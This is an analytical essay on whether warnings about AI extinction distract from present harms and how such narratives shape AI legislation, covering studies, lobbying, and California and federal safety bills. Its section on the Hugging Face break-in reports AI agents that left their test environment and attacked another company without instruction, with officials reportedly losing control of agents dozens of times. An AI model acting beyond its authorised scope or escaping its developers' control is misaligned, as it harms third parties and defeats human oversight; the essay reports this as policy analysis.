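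Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship through which the foundation placed a technology adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about extinction have money and access to lawmakers, but not that anyone took the money from work on discrimination or surveillance, since the foundation might otherwise have spent it on malaria or pandemics. The senators' time is a better example of how one concern could displace another, because a legislature can consider only so many bills.

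Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, have made the most systematic attempt to test the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. They reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts as a claim that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

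They find little support for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. Companies still respond to embarrassing failures, and Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians have also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

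Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they grant that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing biased material from training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so critics have some reason to check the evidence themselves.

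Swoboda and colleagues show more convincingly that the distraction argument is unproven than that it is false. The Google case involved a very public humiliation, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat harms that customers never see, such as the working conditions of people who label data. Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. But that funding might have grown faster during the AI boom without the talk of extinction, so it doesn't rule out some distraction. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that talk, and neither side has found good substitute evidence.

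According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper also argues that rich countries' preoccupation with existential risk overlooks suffering in the global South, and it mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their results cannot answer this criticism.

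Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a well-known critic of AI hype, once supported the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he admitted that he had been wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper, and he thinks the argument fails for policy as well as for individual opinion. He says that since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, people who work on safety and people who work on ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they generally don't want to work together. This is one observer's judgement of American politics, but it goes against the position he had publicly taken.

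### Whether the two concerns share remedies

The LessWrong post defends a stronger claim, that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. Its author, who sides with the safety advocates, says that measures against present harms mostly either help with existential risk or don't affect it, and vice versa. The post allows for exceptions, such as when a fixed budget forces a choice or when remedies that work on today's systems would fail on more powerful ones.

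Loi and colleagues supply an argument for the same conclusion, although they use it to criticise longtermists. They argue that human rights violations erode democracy, that weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and that humanity then cannot deal with threats to its existence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Anyone who accepts either argument has a reason to work on present harms, even if they care only about extinction.

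The overlap between remedies depends on the harm. Soares wants a halt to building more powerful models. That would remove one of the main reasons for the ever larger data centres Hadjadji objects to, but it would not affect the software Palantir already sells to immigration enforcement. An audit for racial bias would not show whether a future model will escape its developers' control.

Some safety advocates also think that attention to present harms distracts from the risk of extinction. The LessWrong post complains that disputes over AI ethics have made "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration, so officials won't listen to warnings about extinction. It offers no data for this, the same fault safety advocates find in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

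### The Hugging Face break-in

The distraction argument assumes that people can tell present harms from speculative ones, and the events of July 2026 made that harder. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

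On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. Safety advocates had warned of this for years and critics had often called it science fiction, but the officials treated it as an ordinary matter of public protection. In a statement from the Iowa Attorney General, the coalition says that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to its members' states.

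California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state relies on its law against unfair and unlawful business practices and alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about the attack and obstructed the investigation, and that company officials had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

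The lawsuit is close to what AlgorithmWatch asked for, since it uses existing law to hold a company to account for a system it has already built. It also undermines one of AlgorithmWatch's arguments. Loi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies like to talk about long-term risks because those risks carry no near-term financial consequences. They reasoned that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. But OpenAI's agents escaped without causing human extinction, and the company now has to defend a lawsuit.

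The break-in shows that research on controlling AI agents can prevent damage now. It does not show that a worse loss of control is likely, and none of this makes extinction a present harm. Nor does the research reduce other present harms. A household near a data centre pays the same electricity bill whether or not OpenAI's agents stay inside their tests, and a reporter who spends a week covering runaway agents has a week less to cover electricity bills.

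## Whether apocalyptic accounts shape regulation in the industry's favour

AI companies could use apocalyptic narratives to influence the law in two opposite ways. They could shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. For example, a company might warn of catastrophe to obtain requirements that only the richest firms can meet, or a law that covers distant dangers but not the products the company already sells. Companies could also try to stop governments from making rules at all, by arguing that regulation would cause national decline, let China win or delay a technology that could save humanity.

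In their interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet attribute Washington's hostility to Europe partly to the European Union's wish to regulate American platforms. They doubt that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, is the main irritant, because they consider it almost harmless. They point instead to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and has allowed some action against Elon Musk's X. The European Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025, and Musk promptly wrote that the EU should be abolished.

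Hadjadji adds that money buys power in the United States. She says the technology industry's contributions, above all those from crypto, were decisive in Trump's re-election, and that French law forbids such unlimited donations. She overstates crypto's role. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political fund, spent more than $130 million on congressional races, backed candidates from both parties and stayed out of the presidential contest. Musk spent at least $250 million helping Trump, but nobody can show that this decided the result. Fairshake is still good evidence for her broader point that money buys power, because AI investors later copied it.

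### Companies that ask for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. He said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world. Days later, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted strict oversight for future superintelligence, but no licences or audits for models well below that level. In June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default.

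This is close to what critics suspect, which is strict rules for machines that don't exist and light ones for products on sale. But anyone who thinks the danger grows with capability would propose the same threshold, even if they didn't own an AI company. Altman never got the licensing agency he proposed, and he later dropped the idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By then the White House opposed regulation, so the change fits Missika's view that most technology executives are pragmatists.

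Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a paper hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, cite her speech as evidence that the narrative of catastrophic AI is creating "political lock-in effects". They also cite Yoshua Bengio's appointment to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill.

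Lock-in normally means that an early decision makes later ones hard to change, and none of these examples demonstrates that. The claim of lock-in appears in the study's introduction and rests on the examples alone, and the study did not set out to test it. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. They examined how the papers define AI, how they estimate when it might escape control, and what social and material conditions they consider. Hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, investment and politics on which AI depends. That is a fair criticism of the academic literature, and Hadjadji would probably welcome it, but it is not evidence about legislation.

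The European example even counts against this argument, because fear of falling behind economically has done more than fear of extinction to weaken Europe's protection against present harms. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and much of the law concerns present harms. It bans social scoring, for instance, and regulates hiring software. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the Act's planned obligations for powerful general-purpose models with self-regulation, because they feared European companies would become less competitive. Two years later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, again to help business.

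Bareis and colleagues also write that the ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk from AI central to American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with the three men's public statements, since Thiel and Andreessen attack AI safety advocates and Vance went to Paris to argue against regulation.

### Companies and politicians who fight rules

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He objected to foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. He also argued for fewer rules by warning of regulatory capture, telling his audience to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, because the rules might serve the incumbent rather than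 the public. Tesquet calls Vance a political creation of Thiel, who paid for much of his successful 2022 campaign.

That spring, Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race. The ban would have applied to laws against biased algorithms as well as laws meant to prevent catastrophes. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

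The industry meanwhile put money into elections:

- Leading the Future, a political fund modelled on Fairshake, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The fund announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York.
- Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, *The New York Times* reported in February 2026.
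- Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These sums show that much of the industry was paying to elect opponents of state regulation, and that it outspent Anthropic several times over. But the money was not spent only to defeat AI laws. The candidates it supports also vote on many other subjects, and Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of fifty state ones.

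In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies.

Left-wing critics make almost the same charge as Sacks. Karpf, for example, complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. But Sacks wanted to remove state laws, while critics on the left want tougher rules on surveillance, labour and data centres. Someone who suspects Anthropic's motives could support either programme, so the suspicion can't settle which laws a legislature should pass. Left-wing critics who repeat the charge without saying which laws they want may end up helping Sacks.

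### Two bills in California

Safety advocates answer that they have backed binding laws that much of the industry fought. SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a good test of that claim. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

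The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did Musk, who owned an AI company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Bareis and colleagues wrongly put the veto in August). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

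The industry's biggest companies helped to kill this bill, which they should have welcomed if talk of catastrophe mainly served the industry. Anthropic remains open to some suspicion, though, because the final version was softer than the original, partly at the company's request. The critics were also right about the bill's scope. It would have done nothing about discrimination or surveillance, and a legislative committee described the models it covered as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Companies have since built models of that size, so the complaint that the bill dealt with hypothetical models is weaker than it looked in 2024.

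A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

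SB 53 fits the theory of capture better than SB 1047 does. The bill that became law was the one an AI company had endorsed, and the leading companies were already voluntarily doing much of what it requires. But it is a poor way to keep small competitors out, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Anthropic's draft for Congress

The best evidence for regulatory capture appeared in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if the danger came from a biological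 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft bill would override some state laws and effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained policies the company had advocated openly since June.

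Anthropic, a company that warns of catastrophe, drafted a bill with a high threshold for government action. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. He reads it as a victory of Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. Hadjadji could have made the same criticism of Palantir. But safety advocates, who also warn of catastrophe, were among the bill's critics, and they would have had no reason to attack it if the warnings were just a tool of the companies.

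A month before the leak, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included groups that worry about extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute, and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

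The request about state laws matters most to people who face present harms. A federal law limited to catastrophe would not reduce their protection as long as their state could still regulate hiring software or chatbots, but one that broadly overrides state laws could leave them with less protection than before. Critics who fear that extinction talk will crowd out other laws should therefore check whether each bill overrides state laws.

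### Three federal bills

An early draft in Congress, proposed in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its uniform national standards were meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

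By December Trahan had revised that bill, and two stronger ones had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. None of the three has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

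| Bill | Sponsors | What sets it apart | Who tests the models | Harms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Catastrophic |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Catastrophic |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government safety standards, possible limits on the pace of development, and liability | Government evaluators inside the companies | Catastrophic, and some present harms |

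MONITOR would revive something like the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Hashim and colleagues say that the Trump administration, which sent Vance to Paris, now vets models itself, and that the bill would in effect make this practice permanent. Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he has heard about the existential threat for years and is glad that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". A critic of regulatory capture would take the companies' enthusiasm as a warning. Requiring approval could protect the leading companies if no one else can afford the process, but it could also restrain them if the regulator is willing to refuse, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on who runs the agency.

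SAFE would be harder for a company to turn to its advantage. Its regulator could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The leading companies would lose most from limits on capability growth if the regulator applied them to everyone, but, like Amodei's proposed slowdown, the limits could also protect whoever is ahead.

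SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so the bill deals with at least one kind of harm that AI already does. Hashim and colleagues mention no provisions in any of the three bills on discrimination, workplace surveillance or household electricity costs near data centres. Those subjects would stay with the states and older laws. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.
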